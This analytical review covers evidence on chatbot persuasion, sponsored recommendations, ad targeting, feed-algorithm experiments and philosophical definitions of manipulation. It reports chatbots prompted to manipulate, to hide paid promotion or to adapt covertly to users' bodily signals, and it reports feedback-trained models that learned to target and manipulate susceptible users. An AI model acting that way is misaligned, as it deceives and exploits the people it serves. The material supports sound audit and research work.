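The odds ratio compares each chatbot with the cards. In the investment studies, 327 people switched and 175 did not after talking to the manipulative chatbot, which gives odds of 1.87. The cards gave odds of 0.54, so the odds ratio is 3.44. People were about 1.9 times as likely to switch with the chatbot as with the cards, not 3.44 times, because the shares who switched were 65% and 35%.

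The effects on actions were smaller. 40% of people agreed to sign a petition after using the manipulative chatbot, compared with 34% after the cards. In the investment task, 62% staked a small bonus on their chosen strategy, compared with 52%. The chatbots did not reliably increase donations or spending on the supplements.

The health results partly reflect the cards, which looked like reviews from other users and were much more persuasive than the cards on the other two subjects. Participants also found the chatbot less knowledgeable and more repetitive on health, perhaps because of the model's built-in safety rules. India's results differed from those of Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. A company therefore learns little about how its chatbot would affect Indian patients by testing it on British voters.

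A second model searched the chatbot's policy conversations for eight manipulative cues. The instructions to manipulate raised the share of replies with at least one cue from 8.8% to 30.3%. But the share of people who switched sides on policy rose only from 46% to 49%, which could be due to chance. On health, the same instructions clearly changed how many people switched.

People were less likely to be persuaded in conversations where the chatbot appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it blamed an outside group or cast doubt on their sources of information. These are only correlations, and a chatbot might appeal to fear because the person is already resisting. The model that detected these cues was less reliable on difficult cases, where it agreed with human judges only 57% of the time.

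An auditor should therefore count manipulative cues and measure changes of mind separately, because the number of cues doesn't show how much a chatbot influences people. DeepMind's experiments also left out the most worrying cases. The funds, supplements and charities were fictitious, participants could lose only a small bonus, and the experiments didn't test techniques aimed at vulnerable people.

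Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026) found larger effects in *When LLMs Manipulate*, but their evidence is weaker. They showed 120 people neutral replies and replies that invoked experts, urgency or popular opinion. Appeals to authority scored 0.58 on an index of vulnerability from 0 to 1, compared with 0.22 for neutral replies. The index adds together compliance, loss of trust and emotional reaction, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that people did what the chatbot recommended. The paper also gives two different correlations, 0.71 and 0.90, between the intensity of the manipulation and the index.

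### A chatbot that reads the body

*Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) combined surveillance with persuasion. Twenty-four people wore a virtual-reality headset that measured their heart rate and pupil size. Each chose four of their own opinions, and GPT-4 Turbo argued against those opinions for six to eight minutes at a time. In half the conversations, software sent the model the sensor readings and instructions to infer the person's state and adjust its tone without mentioning the signals. Participants learned about this only after the second conversation.

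Before they knew, people rated the chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness when it had the readings and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all four conversations, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with the readings (53%) and 12 of 46 without them (26%). With the readings, the chatbot also asked fewer questions and made more flat assertions.

The experiment can't show that the readings caused the difference, because the model always received them together with the instructions to adapt. A group with invented readings would have separated their effects. In a preliminary test, judges saw emotional adaptation in nearly every reply when the model had both readings and instructions, and in 15% when it had only the instructions. The readings therefore changed what the model wrote, but nobody checked whether it had identified people's emotions correctly, and random numbers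 might have worked as well.

After the researchers disclosed the sensing, the gap in persuasiveness ratings shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33. Because the disclosure always came halfway through, tiredness or familiarity could also explain the change. One participant who knew about the sensing still couldn't tell how the chatbot used it.

Although the system used sensors, this was steering rather than state surveillance, because no official judged the participants and nobody penalised them. The system is still more intrusive than an ordinary chatbot, because people can keep an opinion to themselves but can't easily control their pupils. The study had 24 participants from a single university and tested one older model, so its figures are too uncertain to apply elsewhere, but it is a reason to run a larger study.

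### Paid recommendations

Google extended the adverts in its AI-written search summaries to desktop computers in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in January 2026. Within six weeks, the test was reportedly earning at a rate of about $100 million a year, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026).

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how well a chatbot can sell. The researchers asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a book from a real catalogue, using either a search page or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. They had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone who ignored the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

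| How the system presented sponsored books | People who chose one | Accuracy in spotting promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, with instructions to hide the promotion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

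The last column shows how many of the books that people named as promoted really were, with a score of zero for anyone who noticed nothing. Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference by itself. Instructing the chatbot to promote books made a big difference, which was similar for all five models. Hiding the promotion cut the seller's sales of sponsored books by about a third, but it also roughly halved people's ability to spot the promotion.

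Labels barely helped, and the drop from 61.2% to 55.5% could be due to chance. An effect that survives disclosure is often ordinary persuasion, but here many people who saw the label still failed to identify the promoted books, so they didn't clearly understand what was happening. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and about a third kept the book. When the researchers later told them which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in the groups where the chatbot had promoted books, including the group that had seen the labels. That means roughly one in seven of those who had wanted to keep their book changed their minds.

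Most people stood by their choice, which suggests that they did not dislike what they chose. But the researchers picked the sponsored books at random, so those books were on average as good as the rest. A real seller may instead pay most to promote the products that would sell worst without promotion.

A company may also have little reason to make its labels clear. Meguellati and his co-authors describe an earlier study in which users often missed personalised adverts in a chatbot's replies, but trusted the chatbot less when it disclosed them. Users do have some defences. *Just Ask for a Table* reports that a short request for a table defeated sponsored recommendations in twelve models.

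### When nobody tells the model to persuade

DeepMind's researchers also tested the model on simulated users, instructing it only to help them reach a decision. Manipulative cues appeared in 1.9% of its replies, compared with 22.3% when it had a hidden goal and 64.5% when it was told to manipulate. All these rates may be too high, since the model used fewer cues with real people. Ordinary chatbots probably rarely manipulate people this openly.

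A chatbot can change people's opinions even when nobody intends it to. *I understand your perspective* (2026) mentions research from 2024 in which likely voters shifted their views after talking to a model that nobody had prompted to persuade them. The shift could come from the information the model gave or from its political slant, and a company might not notice either cause.

Training can also produce unintended manipulation. Companies train chatbots partly on signs of user approval, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on approval from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else.

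This would be hard to catch in an audit. If 2% of users get manipulative replies and an auditor reads 50 randomly chosen conversations, the chance of seeing no manipulative replies is 0.98^50, or about 36%. Auditors should therefore also test with accounts that seem lonely, desperate or gullible. As with the recommender simulations, the result shows what this kind of training can produce, but not how often it happens in commercial products.

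Flattery is a milder result of the same incentive, since people tend to approve of replies that agree with them. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reviews several experiments on flattery. In one, models gave more flattering personal advice than people did. In others, flattering advice made people less inclined to act considerately in a conflict, and repeated exposure to it lowered their satisfaction with their social lives. A chatbot can have this effect without recommending anything false, for example by repeatedly telling someone that they were right to be angry. However, people seldom adopted a model's moral advice when it came with bad reasons.

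The same paper describes a new experiment in which 992 people discussed their relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some used a chatbot that remembered earlier sessions, some used one with a summary of their answers to a long questionnaire, and some used one with no personal information. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. Personal data did affect how willing people were to seek advice and share information. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so the experiment can't show how their feelings would have changed without one.

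A pilot for this experiment provides a little evidence of how the model behaves without being prompted to steer people. The researchers noticed it making some conversations more emotional and added instructions to prevent this. A company that measured only how long people talked might have left the model unchanged.

Companion chatbots, which companies design to act as friends or partners, raise these concerns most directly. *Simulated Affection, Engineered Trust* recounts that when the company behind Replika, the best-known example, removed the chatbot's sexual content in 2023, some users compared the change to a lobotomy. These were ordinary users, although those who protested may have been more attached than most. The paper argues that people who treat a chatbot as a friend give it more personal and more accurate data, and are less likely to want it regulated.

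Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues cite an experiment by Kirk and colleagues that supports the first step of this argument. Chatbots that sought a relationship had some effect on how attached people became. Access to earlier chats made people more likely to see the chatbot as a friend than as a tool, but it did not affect their social or emotional health. Neither experiment measured whether attachment makes people easier to persuade, which matters now that companies such as Meta choose adverts based on what users tell their chatbots.

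## Measuring whether a feed or an advert changes behaviour

In the chatbot experiments, the researchers decided who talked to the chatbot. Influence is much harder to measure on a working platform, where the company's software selects what each person sees. A betting company's adverts go mostly to people who already like betting, so people who saw one will bet more than people who didn't, even if the advert has no effect.

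### How to run a test

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a betting company's adverts on a social media app make people bet. A sound test has six steps.

1. Name the behaviour in advance. Here it is placing at least one bet in the following month, which is not the same as clicking on the advert. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, ran a cosmetics campaign in which adverts that matched the viewer's personality raised purchases by half and left clicks unchanged.

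2. Define the comparison. Without the advert, the app would have shown people something else. In Meta's Lift tests, as Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, explain, the usual auction runs for everybody. For people in the comparison group, the software then removes the advert just before it appears and shows the runner-up. If the runner-up comes from another bookmaker, the test measures only what the first bookmaker's advert adds. A regulator who worries about betting adverts in general has to withhold all of them.

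3. Randomise, and count everybody in the group they started in, including people who never opened the app. Comparing only those who actually saw the advert brings the original bias back.

4. Choose the sample size before starting, because a test that is too small will often find nothing even when there is an effect.

5. Measure for long enough. An advert may only bring forward a bet that someone would have placed next week. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, cite industry experience that people take about three months to adjust to a changed feed.

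6. Check whom it affects most, using groups chosen in advance. An analyst who tries 20 unrelated groups afterwards has a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" effect even if there are none.

### How many people a test needs

Suppose 2.0% of people bet without the advert and 2.1% with it. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference that isn't there, and want an 80% chance, called the power of the test, of finding one that is. The number of people they need in each group is then

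*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With *p*₁ = 0.020 and *p*₂ = 0.021, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.0402 ÷ 0.000001, or about 315,000 people per group. The web-page test of 3% against 2% needed about 3,800. The difference here is ten times smaller, and because the formula divides by the square of the difference, this test needs about 80 times as many people.

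If 50 million people see an advert that raises the share who place bets from 2% to 2.1%, 50,000 more people bet. Nobody can tell those 50,000 apart from the million who would have bet anyway.

A large platform can detect much smaller effects than outside researchers can. Burtch and colleagues, most of whom work for Meta, examined 3,204 Lift tests with about 15.5 billion observations, an average of 4.8 million people per test. Stray and colleagues, who worked without the platforms' help, had 9,386 people. An experiment of that size, split evenly into two groups, could reliably detect a rise from 2.0% to about 2.9%, but not a much smaller one. Across 50 million users, that rise would mean 450,000 extra people, so an outside researcher could easily miss an effect on 200,000 people that the company would detect clearly. When a company cites independent research that found no effect, a regulator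 should ask for the results of the company's own tests.

### Facebook's experiment on mood

Facebook's 2012 experiment on users' moods shows that a company can detect very small changes in behaviour if it tests enough people. Each time a user viewed the feed, the software had a 10% to 90% chance of hiding each emotional post, depending on the user. Adam Kramer of Facebook and two co-authors from Cornell University then counted emotional words in the users' own posts. When the software removed positive posts, the share of positive words fell by 0.1 percentage points, or one word in a thousand, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. The fall in positive words equals 0.02 standard deviations. Detecting a change that small takes about 39,000 people per group, and Facebook had about 155,000.

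Kramer and his co-authors argued in their 2014 article that even their smallest effect would amount to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook. That is a count of words, which are a crude measure of mood because someone whose friends seem unhappy may hold back good news out of tact. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, was concerned that Facebook might not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out. The researchers had treated acceptance of Facebook's general data policy as consent.

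### Adverts matched to personality

Matz and her co-authors ran their campaigns through Facebook's ordinary advertising tools, which didn't let them target personality directly, so they used a database of personality tests to find "likes" that were associated with a trait. Liking the television series *Stargate*, for example, suggested introversion, and liking a page called "Making People Laugh" suggested extraversion. They then showed each audience adverts written for introverts or for extraverts. The table gives the results of the cosmetics campaign.

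| | Women reached | Purchases | Purchases per 100,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advert matched the audience | 1,576,505 | 238 | 15.1 |
| Advert did not match | 1,553,488 | 152 | 9.8 |

The 54% rise amounts to about five extra purchases per 100,000 women. Matz and her co-authors consider their estimate conservative because they guessed each person's personality from a single like. But they chose the likes associated with the most extreme scores, and matching may matter less for people in the middle. The experiment also had no group without an advert, so it can't show how many purchases the campaign caused.

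In 2018 Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected that the comparison was not properly random. Facebook's software shows each advert to the people predicted to respond to it, so two adverts aimed at the same audience can reach different people within it. The matched advert may have reached people who were already more likely to buy. Matz and her co-authors replied that this was very unlikely to explain their results.

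Burtch and colleagues have since measured how common the problem is by comparing the people in each group on 86 characteristics, including age, gender and the numbers Meta uses to represent a user's interests. In Lift tests, only 0.16% of the differences between groups exceeded 0.2 standard deviations. In A/B tests, which compare adverts with each other and have no group without an advert, 22% did. Using identical settings for each advert largely removed the imbalance, but only three of the 181,890 A/B tests met the study's strictest conditions. An advertiser can therefore use most A/B tests to find out which campaign will bring in more responses, but not to separate the effect of an advert's wording from the effect of the choice of audience.

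The figures from another of Matz's campaigns, for a crossword app, add to the doubt. Among people who scored low on openness to new experience, the matching advert reached 18,210 and the other advert only 8,926, so Facebook was not splitting this audience evenly. The advert written for people low in openness also did at least as well with both audiences:

| Audience | Installs after the "low openness" advert | Installs after the "high openness" advert |
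|---|---|---|
| Low openness | 0.96% | 0.41% |
| High openness | 0.53% | 0.48% |

The difference in the bottom row could be due to chance. Still, on these figures the company could have shown everyone the "low openness" advert and lost nothing by ignoring personality.

### The 2020 election

Before the 2020 US presidential election, Meta and a group of academics ran randomised experiments on consenting Facebook and Instagram users. The academics controlled the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. In one experiment, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), some users had their feeds sorted newest first for three months. They spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and more untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. Other experiments limited reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources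 and also found no effect on attitudes. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* took these results to mean that the algorithm may not be to blame for polarisation.

In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) studied 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users, and removed political adverts from the feeds of randomly chosen users for six weeks. They found no detectable effect on knowledge, polarisation, turnout or opinions of the candidates. For another group of Facebook users, they removed only the adverts that campaigns had targeted using their own lists of voters, which made up 62% of all political adverts. Removing these adverts appeared to increase support for Donald Trump, but the effect was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes tested.

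These adverts may have had little chance to change minds. Campaigns showed them mostly to their own supporters, and undecided voters saw fewer than others. Of the presidential adverts, 46% asked for donations and 26% tried to persuade. The experiment also covered only the last weeks of the campaign, which had already saturated the news. Allcott and colleagues note that advertising may have more effect earlier in a campaign or in less polarised elections. *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024), which reports a companion experiment, found that staying off the platforms in the final weeks had little or no effect on people's political views.

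### Switching a feed on and switching it off

Everyone who received a chronological feed in the 2020 experiment had already been using the platforms, so the algorithm might have influenced them before the experiment began. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, could test this because X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned American users to one of the two for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who completed the study, about a quarter had been using the chronological feed before.

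| Share of users who | Algorithm stayed off | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm stayed on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had no positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| Used X no less than before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |

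After seven weeks, people who had switched X's algorithm on looked much like people who had used it all along. Switching it off changed hardly anything. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed more posts by conservatives and political activists and fewer by news organisations. People who switched it on began to follow conservative activists, and people who switched it off kept following the accounts they had already chosen. An experiment that only switches a feed's algorithm off can therefore miss influence it has already had.

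People who used the chronological feed at the start had chosen it, and may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure. If so, they may be easier to influence, and the algorithm may not have affected other users in the same way. The study also covers only one platform during one summer. Party loyalty and hostility between the parties did not change in either direction.

### Changing the order of posts

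Researchers can also test feeds that no platform offers. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) used a browser add-on that rearranges a user's X feed as it loads. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. For a week in the summer of 2024, the add-on moved these posts down for some of the 1,256 participants and added more of them for others.

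People who saw fewer of these posts felt 2.1 points warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.5 points colder. The plausible range for the first figure is 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be close to zero. In answers to short questions in the feed, anger and sadness also rose and fell with exposure to the posts, but a survey after the experiment found no difference. Most participants noticed no change in their feed.

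Stray and colleagues tested five rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 election. Some moved constructive posts up, one added news from reliable sources, and one replaced some political posts with posts likely to interest supporters of both parties. Together they reduced the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one by 1.5 points out of 100, roughly as much as American polarisation has risen every two and a half years over the long term. Well-being, knowledge of the news and support for political violence did not change.

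The researchers had chosen ten main outcomes in advance, and three changed significantly. If the rankings had no effect and the outcomes were independent, chance would produce three or more significant changes in only about one in 87 experiments. The rankings therefore probably had some effect, although it is less certain that they reduced polarisation in particular.

The effects on time spent were also small. People spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. So a company can't assume that making its feed less divisive will reduce the time people spend on it. People did report slightly worse experiences, mainly with the ranking that added news and one that showed posts contradicting political stereotypes.

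### Cambridge Analytica

In 2016 Alexander Nix, chief executive of the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, was promoting its supposed success in swaying voters by exploiting their psychological vulnerabilities. The company had obtained data from up to 87 million Facebook profiles through a personality quiz app that most of those people had never used. According to *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, the company worked on campaigns in 68 countries and closed in 2018 after several governments began investigations. A British parliamentary committee concluded that relentless targeting of voters' fears and prejudices contributed to a "democratic crisis".

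Most of the evidence that Cambridge Analytica could change behaviour with targeted adverts was sales talk from its chief executive, Alexander Nix, and no controlled test of its adverts has come to light. Britain's Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, reported in 2020 that the company mostly used familiar techniques and commonly available technology. She also found that it had not taken part in the Brexit referendum beyond some early enquiries, although *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* still links it to the Vote Leave campaign. Matz and colleagues, whose research people often cite as proof that such targeting works, said it was uncertain whether a 2016 presidential campaign had used psychological profiles to discourage people from voting, as one press report claimed.

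Taking the data was wrong whether or not the adverts worked, but many people treated the scale of the theft as evidence of how much influence the adverts had. Later research suggests that matching political adverts to personality has some effect. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* reports experiments in which adverts matched to people's openness kept their advantage even after a warning. But these studies mostly measure how persuasive people say an advert seems, and nobody has shown that higher ratings lead to more votes.

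### The sceptics' case

The writer Cory Doctorow argues in *How to Destroy Surveillance Capitalism* (2020) that critics such as Zuboff take the companies' own marketing at face value. When a platform tells advertisers it can control minds, he says, it is trying to raise its prices. He thinks targeting mostly finds people who already want something, and that the platforms' real power comes from monopoly. Tim Hwang, a former Google employee, argues in *Subprime Attention Crisis* (2020) that the online advertising market resembles the subprime mortgage market before 2008. Buyers can't see what they are getting, many adverts reach nobody, and fraud is common.

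The 2020 experiments support the sceptics on political beliefs. But algorithmic feeds kept people on Facebook, Instagram and X for longer, so the sceptics have a weaker case against the claim that platforms influence how people spend their time. That claim is closer to what Zuboff feared.

Political adverts could be worth buying even if their effect was too small for the political advertising study to detect. According to a Cato Institute brief on the study, an extra $1,000 of advertising brought a party at most 8.7 votes from people who would otherwise have stayed at home. Earlier research estimated that the same money spent on television brought about 6 votes. Heavy spending on adverts therefore does not prove that they have a large effect.

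Defenders of the alarmed view reply that small effects add up, and a small effect can matter in a close election. Allcott and colleagues could rule out only changes in opinions of Trump larger than 0.024 standard deviations. On an evenly divided question, a change of that size would move about one person in a hundred from one side to the other, and Joe Biden won Georgia, Arizona and Wisconsin by less than one percentage point. But the experiment did not find such an effect, even though it could not rule one out. Effects also add up only when they point the same way, and rival campaigns partly cancel each other out.

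Small effects might matter more if they lasted. The people who began following activists on X kept seeing their posts, so that influence may well persist, whereas the anger in Piccardi's experiment seems to have faded within days. Stray and colleagues argue that a ranking could run indefinitely, which would sustain the effect without making any single exposure stronger.

The most serious objection to relying on averages is that they can hide an effect on a vulnerable few. Suppose a betting advert has no effect on 99% of people, but the other 1% have a gambling problem, and the advert raises the share of them who bet from 30% to 50%. The overall average rises only from 2.0% to 2.2%, and a test on the general public needs about 81,000 people per group to detect that. A test on people with a gambling problem needs only about 90 per group, but it is difficult to find those people and get their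 consent. Matz and colleagues warn that somebody could aim casino adverts at people with traits linked to compulsive gambling.

Exposure is also uneven. In the 2020 Facebook study, half of the users who still received political adverts saw about nine or fewer a week, but the top 1% saw at least 175. A regulator should therefore ask for the effect on the most exposed and the most vulnerable users as well as the average effect.

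### Measuring from outside

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), the published version of Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, says that platforms "hold the sole power to study the effects of feed-ranking algorithms". The researchers tried to get round this with their add-on. Outsiders have four main methods for measuring these effects, and each can mislead.

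| Method | What it can reveal | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Test accounts, which researchers or their software operate as invented users | What the platform shows to a particular kind of user | Invented users have no real friends, moods or habits, so their feeds may resemble nobody's, and they have no behaviour to influence |
| Browser add-ons, which record or rearrange a volunteer's feed | What real people see, and how they react to a different feed | They usually work only on desktop computers, and the people who install them are unusual |
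| Donated data, which users download from a platform and give to researchers | Real histories, often including phone use and going back years | Donors choose themselves, and the file may omit what the program decided not to show |
| Access under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act | Records from inside the company | Researchers have to know what to ask for, and the company produces the data |

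An auditor who uses test accounts should run several identical accounts of each type to measure how much feeds differ by chance. Two accounts with identical behaviour might see only 70% of the same posts, because the platform is always testing variations. If an account that behaves like a teenager sees 55% of the same posts as one that behaves like a pensioner, then only 15 of the 45 percentage points of difference come from the accounts' behaviour.

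Studies that use add-ons lose participants at every stage. Stray and colleagues persuaded 17,095 people to install theirs, kept 9,386 in the sample and received 3,739 responses to the last survey. They found no sign that people who left differed from those who stayed, but they could only check characteristics they had measured. Gauthier and colleagues offered extra payment for a simpler add-on, and 784 of 6,043 people ran it at the start. Add-on studies also can't show what would happen if a platform changed everybody's feed. Politicians and other popular users might then write differently, which could make the effect larger.

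Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users there. Researchers who study risks to society, such as harm to elections or to children, can ask a national regulator to approve a request for internal data. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data safe. A company can ask for changes to a request if it doesn't have the data, or if handing it over would endanger security or trade secrets. The European Commission's detailed rules, in force since October 2025, include the results of companies' own A/B tests as an example of what researchers can request.

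A separate part of Article 40 covers data that is already public. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to such data.

Internal records would solve the problem of sample size, but comparing people who saw a post with people who did not would bring back the bias that randomisation removes. This is because the ranking program selects posts it predicts each user will like. Researchers with access should first ask for the randomised tests the company has already run and a list of all its tests on the same question. Without the list, the company could hand over only the tests that found no effect.

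## Judging when steering is manipulation, and what is wrong with it

An experiment can show that a message changed what people did, but not whether the influence was wrong. A vaccination reminder and a fake invoice might have exactly the same uplift. Philosophers disagree about when steering becomes manipulation, and their definitions give different answers in three cases:

- An employer enrols every new worker in a pension scheme and takes contributions from their pay. A letter explains this, and anyone can leave by filling in a short form.
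- An app infers from someone's posts and late-night scrolling that they feel low, and at that moment shows them an advert for an expensive skin cream.
- A chatbot discusses a plan for a new airport runway. Everything it tells people is true, but it gives only the arguments in favour.

The advert is plausible. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes an internal Facebook document that an Australian newspaper obtained in 2017. According to the newspaper, it explained how advertisers could reach teenagers as young as 14 when they felt "stressed", "useless" or a "failure". Facebook called the report misleading and said the analysis was not for targeting adverts.

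### Does manipulation have to be hidden?

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum count an influence as manipulation only if it is covert and exploits a weakness. They call it covert if the person is unaware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to understand their own decision. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, they judge nudges by whether they are hidden and whether they exploit a weakness or help to correct it. Nutrition labels are fine by this standard. Putting fruit at eye level is plausibly manipulative, though they allow that the benefits may justify it.

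The pension seems acceptable, because the letter explains it. The default relies on people's reluctance to fill in forms, but the same reluctance would otherwise keep out workers who want to save. The advert is manipulation if the person doesn't know why it appeared. Whether the chatbot manipulates users depends on what they think they are talking to. If it tells them it works for the airport, they can discount its arguments as they would a lawyer's speech, but if it poses as a neutral guide, it hides how its arguments were selected and exploits their trust.

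The main objection is that manipulation can be open. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, imagines Zaire, an expert in online marketing who has no plans for children. As she approaches 30, she sees more and more adverts for baby products. She knows why she is seeing them, but she still begins to doubt her choice. Klenk also borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which a father openly tries to stop his daughter from going to New York. He tells her repeatedly that her parents will be "sick with fear", and she feels guilty and cancels the trip.

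Susser and his co-authors reply that overt guilt trips are usually failed attempts at hidden influence, because people who know about an influence can allow for it. Klenk thinks this puts the burden on the wrong person. If a sales trick is manipulation only when the customer misses it, then it becomes innocent whenever a customer happens to notice, and the remedy is to train customers instead of restraining sellers. This criticism is a little unfair, since the three also write that what matters is the attempt to hide the influence, so a seller who gets caught has still tried to manipulate. But their reply doesn't cover the case of the father, who hides nothing.

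When a chatbot promoted certain books, "Sponsored" labels barely reduced the share of people who chose them. This also suggests that secrecy is a warning sign of manipulation but not a requirement for it, and that a company can't clear itself just by publishing an explanation.

### Does the influence show people reasons?

Klenk defines manipulation by indifference rather than secrecy. On this view, somebody manipulates when they try to make another person do, think or feel something without caring whether their method shows that person any reasons for it. Klenk's (2024) example in *Rethinking Manipulation* is YouTube's "watch next" program, which suggests videos to keep people watching, whether or not they have any reason to watch them.

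The skin cream advert is clearly manipulation by this test, because the app chose the moment for its effect on sales. More surprisingly, the pension default counts too. Workers may have good reasons to save, but the default works equally well on those who never read the letter. Klenk accepts this result and treats the word as neutral. He suspects manipulation is often permissible, as when parents steer young children.

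Whether the chatbot manipulates users depends on how the company chose its arguments. Klenk cites the philosopher Moti Gorin's example of a politician who gives voters good arguments only because she has worked out that they will win votes. A chatbot that writes several replies and sends the one most likely to change the user's mind, as in one of the experiments on political persuasion, resembles this politician even if all its facts are true.

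Klenk's definition may be too broad. A job applicant wears a suit to make an impression, and the suit reveals almost nothing about how well they would do the job, but few people would call this manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised by Robert Noggle in 2026) uses a similar example against definitions based on non-rational influence, and the example seems to count against Klenk's as well. Klenk acknowledges the risk of classifying too much generative AI as manipulative. Voters also hear the same speech whether the politician is sincere or cynical, so the test depends more on the speaker than on what happens to the listener.

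Still, the test is useful for judging companies, because their choices leave records. Klenk suggests comparing the method someone used with the one they would have used if they had wanted to show people reasons. For the skin cream, that might be an advert that gives the ingredients and price and appears at any time of day. If the company tried this version and dropped it because it sold less, records of the trial will show that the company cared more about sales than about giving people reasons.

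### Does it lead people into a mistake?

Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) defines manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that hardly matters to the decision. Uber's app is an example of misdirected attention. Susser and colleagues describe how it might tell drivers who tried to stop work that they were $10 away from making $330. The message was visible, but the target was arbitrary and had little to do with whether the driver should go home.

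In Noggle's original account, influence is manipulation only if the influencer thinks the result is a fault. An employer who sincerely believes in saving therefore does not manipulate workers by enrolling them in a savings plan by default, even if this hurts some of them. For example, a worker with credit card debt at 20% interest would usually do better to pay it off than to put money into a fund that grows by 5% a year, unless the employer adds a large contribution.

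Whether the advert is manipulative depends on the product. If the app showed a counselling helpline, the person's low mood would be a good reason to pay attention to it. The skin cream advert encourages them to treat sadness as a reason to buy something that won't relieve it. Both would use the same data and timing, so a ban on targeting people by mood would stop the helpline too. The chatbot leads people into a mistake if they become more confident about the runway than the full evidence warrants. That is likely if they hear five arguments for the runway and don't realise there are others against it.

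Pressure is harder to explain on this account. A parent who buys a phone to stop a teenager's nagging may have no false beliefs and no inappropriate emotions. In a 2025 book, Noggle answers that pressure makes people act against their own better judgement, which is also a mistake. That describes someone who allows notifications at the tenth request and regrets it. But if agreeing does little harm and the requests would otherwise continue for a year, agreeing is sensible, yet the nagging still looks manipulative.

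Judging manipulation by the influencer's own standards excuses a fanatic who spreads panic and sincerely believes it is justified. Some philosophers therefore prefer objective standards, but then someone has to decide which fears and desires are appropriate.

### Does it respect people's ability to think a choice over?

In *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don’t Notice*, Sunstein calls manipulation trickery that prevents people from using their capacity to deliberate, for example by hiding crucial information or burying terms in small print. In *Defining Manipulation* (2025), a chapter of his book on the subject, he accepts that there is no single definition and works with the idea of an influence that "does not respect its victim's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice".

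Sunstein distinguishes nudges from manipulation. The pension respects people's capacity to choose if the letter is clear and the form is short. The advert does not, because the app picks a moment when the person is probably least able to think the purchase over. The chatbot invites people to think but withholds crucial information, so it also fails to respect their capacity to choose unless it tells them it is arguing for one side.

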